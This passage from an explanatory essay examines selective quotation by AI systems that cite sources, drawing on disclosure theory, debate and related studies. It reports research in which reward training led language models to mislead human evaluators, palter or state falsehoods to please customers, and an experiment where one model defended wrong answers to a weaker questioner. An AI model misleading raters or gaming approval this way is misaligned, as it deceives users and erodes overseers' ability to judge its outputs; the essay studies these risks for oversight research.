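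| | Plausible and supported | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotes | not applicable | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

Raters accepted 59.3% of the answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Even if raters accepted every truthful answer, at least 37% of all the answers, or more than three-fifths of those accepted, passed as supported without being true. Retrieving and quoting sources also barely changed the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from plain Gopher's. The share of truthful answers fell, probably because GopherCite hardly ever dodges a question, and on this benchmark a dodge counts as truthful.

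The examples suggest two explanations. One is about what raters count as true. GopherCite answered that Red Bull gives you "wings", based on a slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the hero of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do burn them. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't literally true. But the training data hadn't dealt with slogans and fiction, so nobody had noticed that raters would accept answers based on them. The raters did reject an answer about palm lines that came from a joke article. Clearer instructions and some adversarial examples would probably fix much of this.

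The other explanation is that the right documents may not exist. There may be no page to quote in support of a true answer about Red Bull, and instructions to raters can't supply one. Menick and colleagues regard this as the deeper problem and suggest letting the model argue from common sense as well as from quotes.

Neither case is an omission. In the Red Bull case there may have been nothing to leave out, and in the *Fahrenheit 451* case the rater could see the page's title. To measure omission, the researchers would have had to search the retrieved pages for passages that contradict each answer. Some of the 37% may well involve such passages, but we can't tell how many from the two scores. The scores do show that raters can judge a false answer well supported even when nothing is hidden from them.

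WebGPT did better on the same benchmark. Nakano and colleagues report that 75% of their best model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which beat every version of GPT-3 they tried. They credit the model's preference for reliable sources, which came partly from filtering by Bing, the search engine behind WebGPT, and partly from their instructions to labellers. The comparison with GopherCite is loose, since different people rated the answers and the WebGPT team cut each one to 50 tokens. Still, a system that quotes its sources can improve on the model it started from. WebGPT also made mistakes of its own when it relied on an unreliable page, as when it told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

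### Selection that needs no special reward

A model can present evidence one-sidedly even if training never rewarded it for doing so. It may have picked up a slant from its original training text or from the people it imitated, or the first few search results may have led it in one direction. To show that the reward caused the one-sidedness, a study has to compare the same model before and after training with that reward, or compare models trained on different rewards.

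Nakano and colleagues reported an early sign of cherry-picking, WebGPT's habit of accepting a question's assumptions, but it doesn't pass this test. They did study the habit in a small experiment, for which they wrote three questions about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. One question was sceptical, one was neutral, and one took the false belief for granted. For the moon landing, the questions were whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. Three WebGPT models of different sizes answered all 60 questions.

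The models seemed to answer inaccurately more often when a question assumed the false belief, though the sample was too small to be sure. But all three models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this. The largest model rejected them most often. A reward model had also selected its answers most heavily, choosing the best of 64, compared with the best of 4 for the smallest model. If the reward had encouraged WebGPT to tell people what they already believed, one would expect the largest model to reject the false beliefs least often, although the difference in model size could be masking an effect.

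A version of WebGPT trained only to imitate people showed a clearer slant. The researchers asked it 64 times what a wedding looks like. America or Americans appeared in 20 answers, and only 4 focused on another named culture. Eight answers included the caveat that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included typically Western details. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the slant came from the original training text, the search results, and the viewpoints of their contractors and their own team.

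The most thorough evidence about selection of this sort comes from an audit of deep research agents. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave each agent a fixed pool of documents, so that they knew everything it could have read. Each document $i$ in a pool of $N$ has a score $Y_i$ between −1 and 1, which records which side of the question it favours and how strongly. The evidence as a whole points to

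$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

and the audit compares this figure with the average score of the documents the agent opened.

In one experiment the team used a public agent, Open Deep Research, running on the language model Qwen2.5-32B. They kept its planning and writing unchanged and replaced only its search tool, so that each run searched a pool of documents about one of 36 debatable claims. They paired the runs, with the search tool ranking supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other.

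After two documents, the average of what the agent had read was typically 0.57 away from the average of the whole pool, on a scale with a range of only 2. Twin runs with access to the same documents ended up 0.58 apart. When the team classified the documents read and the whole pool as positive, neutral or negative, the two fell into different categories in 49% of cases. Early differences also led to further ones. Both twins started with the same query, but by the fourth search 64% of the pairs were sending different queries and 75% had chosen different sequences of documents.

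The effect was smaller on medical questions. With 200 questions from systematic reviews and 3,169 studies, the average error after four rounds of searching was 0.17, and the gap between the two orderings was 0.24.

The agents' own choices matter as well as the ranking. In a further 4,800 runs on the medical questions, Xiao and colleagues compared the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, and its decision about when to stop with a fixed ten rounds. They repeated every combination three times. The effect of the agent's document choices was moderately repeatable for a given question, with a correlation across repeats of about 0.68, but the effect of its stopping decisions was close to noise, at about 0.10. So an agent choosing what to read tends to lean the same way each time it gets the same question.

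The reward did not differ between runs in any of these experiments. The language models had presumably been through preference training earlier, so reward may have influenced how they search. But it can't explain why the same agent reads different evidence when the search tool lists the same documents in a different order.

The team chose how strongly the ranking favoured one side, so the gap of 0.58 isn't an estimate for ordinary web search. The audit also scores what an agent read, not what it wrote, and an agent that has opened two supporting documents may still write a cautious report. Citation checks would miss the problem, because a report can accurately describe every document the agent opened and still misrepresent the pool they came from.

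Xiao and colleagues also give a method for correcting this. It predicts every document's score, then adjusts the average using the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those it had been unlikely to pick. With the public agent, this reduced the error by 60%. But the method needs a list of everything the agent could have read and a log of how likely each choice was, and raters have neither. And if the agent had no chance of reaching some fraction $\rho$ of the pool, the true average could lie anywhere in an interval $2\rho$ wide, and no analysis of the documents it did read can narrow that interval without further assumptions.

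### Selection that comes from the reward

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did test two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, both before and after training with a reward for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a customer who could see only the prices asked for a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked the feature, or didn't know either way.

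Training made the assistant far more likely to claim that the feature was present. When it had information that the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b made this claim 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the models believed from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the models had mostly stopped being committed to reporting the facts, but had not become much more confused about them.

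These are plain falsehoods, but Liang and colleagues also measured "paltering", which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. An adviser palters by saying that a fund has had strong returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering is very close to selective quotation, and it became more frequent and more harmful after training. Since the reward is what changed, this is evidence that rewarding a model for pleasing people can teach it to be selective with the truth.

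This measurement is uncertain, however, because a language model decided which answers counted as paltering, and people who labelled the same categories of misleading speech agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. The assistant also had nothing to quote and no software to stop it from lying, so it is hard to know what a policy would do if a verbatim check blocked the easiest lies. It might palter more, or it might tell the truth because that had become the easier way to earn reward.

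In Pham and colleagues' experiment, a reward for supported sentences also clearly caused omission. It made the answers much shorter, though short answers aren't necessarily one-sided.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of rewarding a model for convincing people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Its main task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and write an argument for its choice, often with quotes. Wen and colleagues started with a version of Llama-2-7B that had been trained to imitate human arguments. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare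 the outputs of two models. In a second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests.

People then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

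| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training changed how often people believed the outputs but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

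As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward only for being correct. Correctness went up, and the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the larger increases came from those rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Some of the misleading arguments relied on selective quotation. One question was what the Belphins in a science fiction story are. The right answer was robots. The model chose "an alien race" both before and after training, each time quoting fragments of the story as support. The evaluators objected that the fragments chosen before training did not rule out robots, but they accepted the ones chosen after training.

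But the experiment did not isolate selective quotation. No software checked the quotes, and the model invented evidence both before and after training. After training, its inventions were more convincing, its arguments were more consistent and its fallacies were harder to spot. The study includes examples of each but no estimate of how much of the rise in errors came from cherry-picking.

A more serious objection comes from Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, who had planned to build on this work. They became suspicious when the models they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They checked the code and reported what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts. The code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy read it. They estimate that this left too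 little text to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. In those cases the policy couldn't find out the right answer and its reward couldn't depend on it, so training could only teach the policy to sound right.

The three then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both it and the policy the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer showed any sign of gaming its reward. Next, they kept the other changes but again cut the policy's passages short and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human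 study. They accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how much of that incentive shows up under normal training conditions.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check long documents and the human judges in earlier debate research had not seen the whole story either. The ICLR Blogposts critique answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

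The critics seem right that this was a poor model of ordinary training. But one of the two flaws is part of how quote-supported answering works, since GopherCite's reward model, by design, never saw the documents either. The other flaw applies much less, because GopherCite's policy was given up to about 4,000 tokens of relevant text and could often find the right answer.

Wen and colleagues withheld the passage from the reward model and most of it from the policy. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll either gave both models the full passage or restricted both again. Neither team trained a policy that could read the full passage against a reward model that saw only the argument. Such an experiment would directly measure how much selective quotation the reward produces if it checked that quotes were verbatim and counted the contrary passages the policy left out before and after training.

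## Whether a sceptical reader can do without an opponent

The reader who became 88% sure that the supplement works took two hand-picked studies at face value. Economists have studied more sceptical readers since about 1980, in a field called disclosure theory. One of its main results is that, under certain conditions, a sceptical reader can get all the evidence out of a single interested party. This is a serious objection to the idea that a quoting policy needs an opponent.

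### How silence becomes bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a seller who has several pieces of data about a product and wants to sell a buyer as much of it as possible. The seller may report or conceal any of the data but can't misreport them, for instance because the buyer can verify them. A quoting policy is in roughly the same position when its quotes are checked to be verbatim.

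In the earlier example, each of the ten studies is positive with probability 0.8 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't. We assume here that the policy has found all ten studies and can quote any number of them. Its goal is always to make the reader believe that the supplement works, and the reader knows all this.

If the policy never quoted anything, the reader's belief would stay at 50%. But six positive studies out of ten justify a belief of 71%, so a policy with six or more would do better to quote them all. Once the reader expects that, an answer without quotes implies five positives or fewer, and the reader's belief drops to about 3%. Five positives justify 20%, so a policy with five would now also do better to quote them all. An answer without quotes then implies four or fewer, which puts the reader's belief below 1%. Four positives justify nearly 3%, so a policy with four would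 do better to quote them too, and so on until only a policy with no positive studies has nothing to gain from quoting. Economists call this process unravelling.

A policy that quotes only some of the studies does no better. If it quotes the three positive studies and leaves out the rest, the reader concludes that the other seven had null results, since the policy would have quoted any further positive one. The reader's belief falls to about 0.3%, the same as after reading all ten. Quoting only two of the three would lower it to 0.03%, because the reader would then count eight null results.

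Milgrom's general proof is shorter. Let $x$ be everything the seller knows, $r(x)$ the seller's report and $\theta$ the quality of the product. The seller can always report everything, and so never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would:

$$E[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge E[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x$$

A buyer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average, so both sides of this inequality have the same average, $E[\theta]$. If one quantity is never smaller than another and their averages are equal, the two must always be equal. The buyer therefore always reaches the estimate that the full data justify. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who used it in a 1980 paper on product warranties.

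If raters read quotes this way and only three of ten studies were positive, a quoting policy would get almost no reward for answering that the supplement works. The policy chooses its own answer, so it could get more reward by saying that the supplement doesn't work. The raters' scepticism would then serve the same purpose as an opponent.

### What the reader has to know

The policy needs enough room to show its evidence. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only $k$ pieces of data. The seller reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If even the worst one reported is a positive study, the buyer can't tell whether the rest are positive or negative.

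Suppose the policy has room for two quotes. It can show two positive studies almost every time if the supplement works, and 85% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing two positives multiplies the odds that the supplement works by only $1/0.85 \approx 1.18$. A reader who starts at 50% and knows that the policy picked the two studies from ten moves to about 54%.

The sceptical reader avoids false confidence but learns very little. If they said "it works" whenever their belief was above 50%, they would be right 57% of the time, and the trusting reader would give the same verdicts. A reader who saw two studies drawn at random could be right about 78% of the time.

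Room for a few more studies helps a sceptical reader a lot. A reader who sees four positive studies picked from ten becomes 74% confident that the supplement works, and one who sees six becomes 95% confident, because a useless supplement rarely has six positive studies. Selected evidence is more informative when a bad case would struggle to fill the available space. GopherCite's answers had room for one quote, and almost any case can supply one. A long report from a recent research agent has room for dozens, but the agent may also have far more than ten documents to choose from.

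The reader must also know that the policy found the evidence. In a 1985 model by the economist Ronald Dye, the interested party sometimes has no information, so a party with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. In the example of the ten studies, suppose the policy can quote freely and quotes three positives, but the reader thinks it had only an 80% chance of finding each study. The reader's belief is then about 9% instead of 0.3%. If the chance was 50%, the belief is 62%.

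The same calculation applies when the reader doesn't know how many studies exist. If each of ten laboratories had a 50% chance of having tested the supplement, three quoted positives again lead to 62%. The reader can't distinguish a study that nobody ran from one that the policy missed or one that it found but left out.

Human raters rarely know either of these things, and GopherCite's raters had no list of the pages Google had returned. Unintentional gaps in the evidence are also common, since Xiao and colleagues found that what an agent reads depends partly on the order of its search results. A rater who sees no contrary evidence therefore has little reason to assume the policy saw any.

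Milgrom points out that the result depends on the buyer being able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Developers usually have a log of the pages a policy opened, and showing it to raters would partly meet this condition. But if raters counted unfavourable pages in the log against an answer, training would discourage the policy from opening them.

### How sceptical people are

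Even with a known corpus and plenty of room to quote, doing without an opponent requires readers to be sceptical in practice. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are, using a simple laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information had accurate expectations, on average, of how receivers would react.

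Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to selective quotation in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They paired 414 students as senders and receivers. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and a number of balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in a yellow urn these proportions were reversed. The sender could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, but could not fake them. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more if that probability was higher. Both players knew how many balls had been drawn.

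Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from fifty. In all six versions of the game, their guesses averaged 5 to 12 percentage points above the best response to how senders actually behaved. When a sender with no surplus balls showed nothing, guesses were 10 points too high in the one-ball game and 15 points too high in the three-ball game.

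Receivers made errors of similar size when senders selected which balls to show and when senders stayed silent, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. Senders with more balls than they could show filled 95% to 100% of the available places. Similarly, a quoting policy that always fills its quotation slot leaves no visible gap that might make a rater suspicious.

The next table covers the versions in which senders could show three balls. It gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess, where 1 would mean the receiver always knew the colour. The middle row gives the correlation for an ideal receiver who responds perfectly to what the real senders did.

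| | Three balls drawn | Ten drawn | Fifty drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Real senders, ideal receiver | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Real senders, real receivers | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Selection can help a sceptical reader. In theory, three balls picked from ten tell a sophisticated receiver more than three balls drawn at random. A red urn yields at least three As in ten draws 90% of the time and a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so a sender with a yellow urn usually has to show something worse. With fifty draws, even a yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so seeing them means little. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) proves a related result for experimental data. Selection that the reader anticipates can make a sample more informative, for example when the noise follows a normal distribution. But a policy that searches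 the web for one or two quotes is probably closer to the fifty-ball game than to the ten-ball one.

In the fifty-ball game, real senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. Of these senders, 17% showed their best balls when the urn was red and avoided doing so when it was yellow. They averaged 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. People may accept a lower score because they dislike deceiving others. A policy might start out with a similar habit, but reinforcement learning on raters' approval would tend to remove the habit because it earns less approval.

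Receivers seem to find it especially hard to use what a sender discloses to judge what the sender withholds. In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes than when they could disclose only one. They expected receivers to become more suspicious if they revealed one attribute and withheld the other, but receivers did not.

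Better training might help raters, but the subjects Farina and colleagues studied still made the errors above in the last 15 of 30 rounds, even though they saw the urn and all the available balls after every round. GopherCite's raters never found out what the other retrieved pages contained, so they had no comparable chance to learn.

Developers could tell raters, or a grading model, to assume the worst about anything an answer leaves out. But this would make them too sceptical when nothing is missing. If only three studies exist and all are positive, a reader should be 95% confident in the claim, but one who assumes there are seven hidden null results would be only 0.3% confident. A model trained on such judgments would learn to avoid true answers whenever the available evidence is thin.

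Asking for more quotes is a milder option. When ten balls were available, letting senders show three instead of one raised the correlation for real receivers from 0.26 to 0.62. When fifty were available, it made no significant difference.

### Two informed parties with opposite interests

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the reader is sophisticated and knows what evidence could exist and what each party wants. Competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

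The supplement example shows why if we add a second party, one that wants the reader to believe that the supplement doesn't work. Both parties have found all ten studies and can quote freely. The reader is as trusting as before and updates on whatever they quote. If the reader's belief that the supplement works is higher than the full record justifies, the second party gains by quoting everything, and if it is lower, the first party does. The only stable outcome is therefore a belief that matches the full record, at 0.3%. The reader doesn't have to know how many studies exist or draw any conclusion from what the parties leave out.

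This is a strong argument for an opponent, since the experiments suggest that readers are only partly sceptical. But Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed. For example, two sellers of the same supplement would both quote the positive studies. An opponent with the right incentives leaves the reader just as badly off if it hasn't found the null results.

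Limited room causes trouble here too. Suppose each side may quote three studies, and the record consists of three positives and seven nulls. The reader sees three of each and, taking them at face value, puts the probability that the supplement works at 31%. A record of seven positives and three nulls would justify 96%, but the reader would see the same six results and again settle on 31%. Neither record is unusual, since a useless supplement produces the first 27% of the time and one that works produces the second 20% of the time. For the reader to tell the records apart, one side would have to make a claim about the whole record, such as "seven of the ten trials found nothing", and the other side would have to be able to challenge it.

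An opponent's usefulness also depends on what it is allowed to do. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. One party can then cross-examine the other to persuade the court that the other party withheld something relevant. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the verdicts worse. An opponent that only raises the suspicion of an omission is therefore less useful than one that produces the missing study.

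### Questioning a single model

A sceptical reader could also choose which evidence the policy must quote, instead of guessing why it left some out. Suppose the reader has a list of the ten studies, picks three at random and asks the policy to quote their results. The chance of picking the three positive ones is 1 in 120.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, turn this idea into a procedure with guarantees. A person reviews one fixed claim by a language model and asks for details to check. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model replies, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

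$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a single failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. With $\delta = 0.05$, the score must reach 20. If the claim is false, the score isn't expected to grow at any check, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds without an opponent, even if the model is dishonest and no matter how it adapts its answers.

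Zhang and colleagues' running example is a conference schedule that the model says has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as two sessions not sharing a speaker at the same time, and checks requirements at random. If only one of 100 requirements is violated, each check has a 1% chance of picking it. With $\delta = 0.05$ and an organizer who checks correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks must pass before the organizer can accept the schedule, far more than the 20 allowed in this example. Adding checks also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because the organizer can make a mistake on each one. If each check is correct 90% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 12% chance of passing 20 checks.

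The organizer can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks is random. Follow-up questions alone give no guarantee, because the model's earlier answers may have influenced what the organizer thinks to ask.

This procedure solves the problem of limited room, and the reader doesn't have to interpret silence. But it needs a full list of requirements. The organizer could write one before asking the first question, whereas nobody has such a list for the open web. If the policy supplied the list of studies, it could leave the null results off it. Claims about the balance of evidence are also difficult, because a supplement that works will usually have a few null results, and under these rules the first one found could lead the reader to reject a true claim.

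Zhang and colleagues also discuss single-prover protocols, in which one model has to convince a checker without any opponent. They cite Chen and co-authors (2026), who describe the task as a computation in which some steps are human judgements, taken as correct by definition. An algorithm checks the claim and needs only a few of these judgements to catch a false one. To use this for the supplement, someone would first have to write down a complete procedure for finding and weighing studies.

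Without prescribed checks, the results depend heavily on which model asks the questions. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questions another and then accepts or rejects its answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. The smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence.

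The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, even though Sonnet was now simply trying to answer. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false first answers unchanged, and only 25% of the true ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same test, accepted 37% of the false answers and 73% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

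## What an opponent guarantees in theory

Questioning a single model gives a guarantee only when the questioner has a full list of things to check. An opponent can make the list unnecessary by looking for flaws itself and reporting what it finds. Milgrom and Roberts showed that this protects even a trusting reader if both sides know the whole record and can quote it freely. Debate theory deals with the harder case where the record or the argument is far too long to read out.

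### What each move adds

Irving and colleagues approach this case through complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$, which reads a question $q$ and any arguments and returns "true" or "false". $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The players have unlimited computing power.

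In the table, $\exists x$ means "there is some $x$ such that" and $\forall y$ means "for every $y$".

| Moves before the verdict | The claim wins if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None, the judge works alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| One player supplies evidence $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| An opponent then replies with $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| The players alternate for $n$ moves | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P |
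| The number of moves grows with the question | the same, with more moves | PSPACE |

One player can help a judge settle questions whose answers are too hard for the judge to find but easy to check. To prove that a large number isn't prime, for example, the player names two factors and the judge multiplies them. Once an opponent can reply, the player's evidence has to survive every possible reply. If the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. Nobody could go through all the possible games, but a beginner could learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game and counting the score.

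Quote-supported answering has one move, like the second row, with the quote as $x$, but a quote is usually weaker than the evidence in that row. In the class NP, a false claim has no $x$ that passes the check, just as a prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself. The small trial of the cold remedy, by contrast, exists whether or not the remedy works, so a judge who is satisfied by one positive trial will accept the claim in both cases. With an opponent, the claim that the remedy works wins only if no counter-quote defeats it, and quotes from the three larger trials defeat it.

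Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, a debate with a suitably chosen fast judge reaches the right answer if both players play perfectly. They offer this as an analogy, not as a prediction about real models. The proof requires that the players always find the best move and that the judge never errs on the small question left at the end. They expect that above some level of judging skill, only the models' own ability would limit debate, but whether people reach that level is an open question.

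Some questions can't be settled in a debate of reasonable length. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a player who admits this, as long as the player can defend the admission. If one player said that the evidence on the cold remedy was too thin to judge, the other would have to produce trials showing that it wasn't. The standard for accepting such an admission is hard to set. Debate's designers would notice if "nobody can know" always won, which would make debate useless, but they might miss cases where a player should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't prove that.

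### Claims that one quote cannot prove

In the table's terms, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher is true if every attempted counterexample $y$ fails, so the player who makes the claim needs no evidence $x$.

The formula covers every possible reply, but a real opponent offers only the replies it can find, so its silence supports a claim only as far as its search was thorough. Suppose a judge gives a similar negative claim a 50% chance of having a counterexample. If the opponent would have found an existing counterexample 90% of the time, its silence lowers that chance to 9%. If it would have found one only half the time, the chance is still 33%.

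Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows why a debater has to state negative claims in its own words and let the other side attack them. In the debates with six pixels, most of the successful lies passed off some other digit as an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, and most of the ink in a 5 would also fit an 8. An honest player would have won if it could have revealed a blank pixel where an 8 has a stroke. Verbatim quotes have the same limitation, since they show what someone wrote but can't show that nobody wrote something.

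Statistical claims are harder to settle. Menick and colleagues give the example that less than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", a claim that no single article can prove or refute.

Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for counting prime numbers that would also work here. Suppose there are 100,000 articles about plants, in a fixed order, and a player claims that 4,000 of them contain the word. The player must also say how many of the 4,000 are in each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The player then splits that half in the same way. After 17 splits only one article is left, and the judge reads it. Until then, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count for the articles being split.

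A debate could use this method to test a claim like "seven of the ten trials found nothing", which a limited number of quotes from each side can't establish. The method needs a complete list of the trials and an opponent who can tell which half of the list has the wrong count. The opponent can do that here by counting, but in some other arguments it can't tell which part is wrong, which causes the most serious known problem for debate.

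Claims about probabilities require a different reward as well. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider a statement that has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who claims the chance is 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time, so training debaters to win as often as possible teaches them to overclaim. They instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The small gain from overclaiming when the statement is true is outweighed by the large loss when it is false.

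### Two players who reveal only true facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simpler game that is closer to an exchange of quotes. The world in this game is a list of facts called features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the right answer is some function $f$ of those values. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, $a_1$ and $a_2$. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed $N$. They never misreport a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

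The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them by Bayes' rule and ends with an estimate $\hat f$. The first debater's reward is

$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's is the opposite. Each therefore wants its own answer to be closer to the judge's final estimate. Like the trusting reader in the supplement example, the judge makes no allowance for the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal.

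If the answer depends on no more than $N$ features, optimal play always leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, whatever the other does. But with $N+1$ relevant features, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause such failures. One kind is unfair to one side. If a claim requires many conditions to hold, the debater defending it has to reveal them all, while the other debater only has to avoid helping. Suppose the claim is that none of forty trials found a serious side effect. After hearing about five trials that found none, the judge still knows nothing about the other thirty-five.

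The presidents claim has the same structure, but an opponent makes it easy to settle because the judge can draw a conclusion from the opponent's silence. An opponent who knows all forty trials and hasn't produced a bad one almost certainly has none to produce, but the judge in this model doesn't infer that. The debaters also can't claim that none of the forty is bad and challenge each other to find an exception, since they can only reveal features. Kovařík and Carey think that such broad claims, which commit a debater to something the other can attack, are critical to debate's success. Exchanging verified quotes without them would give up much of what an opponent can offer.

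Other questions are unstable. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of features equal 1. Until the last relevant feature appears, the judge either has learnt nothing or keeps swinging between near certainty of one answer and near certainty of the other. The same would happen in real debates if each new argument were so persuasive that the judge always sided with the last speaker.

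Distraction is the remaining problem. A dishonest debater can reveal a fact that seems to refute the other side unless a further fact explains it, and the honest debater must then use a turn to supply that further fact. If an objection is easy to raise but takes several facts to answer, the dishonest debater can stall until the turns run out.

The model also provides a test for whether a debate is going wrong. If the judge's final estimate shifts by $\delta$ depending on which side speaks last, the debate can be wrong by at least $\delta/2$. The digit experiment fits this pattern. With four pixels and a liar who didn't have to commit to a particular false digit, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved last and 51.0% when the liar did. When the liar had to commit in advance, the order changed the honest player's win rate by only three points.

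Debate does better when each fact is separate evidence for or against the answer, as in the example of the ten studies. Each study then changes the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, so both debaters do best by revealing their strongest evidence first. The error in the final log-odds is the difference in total strength between the evidence that each side had no room to reveal.

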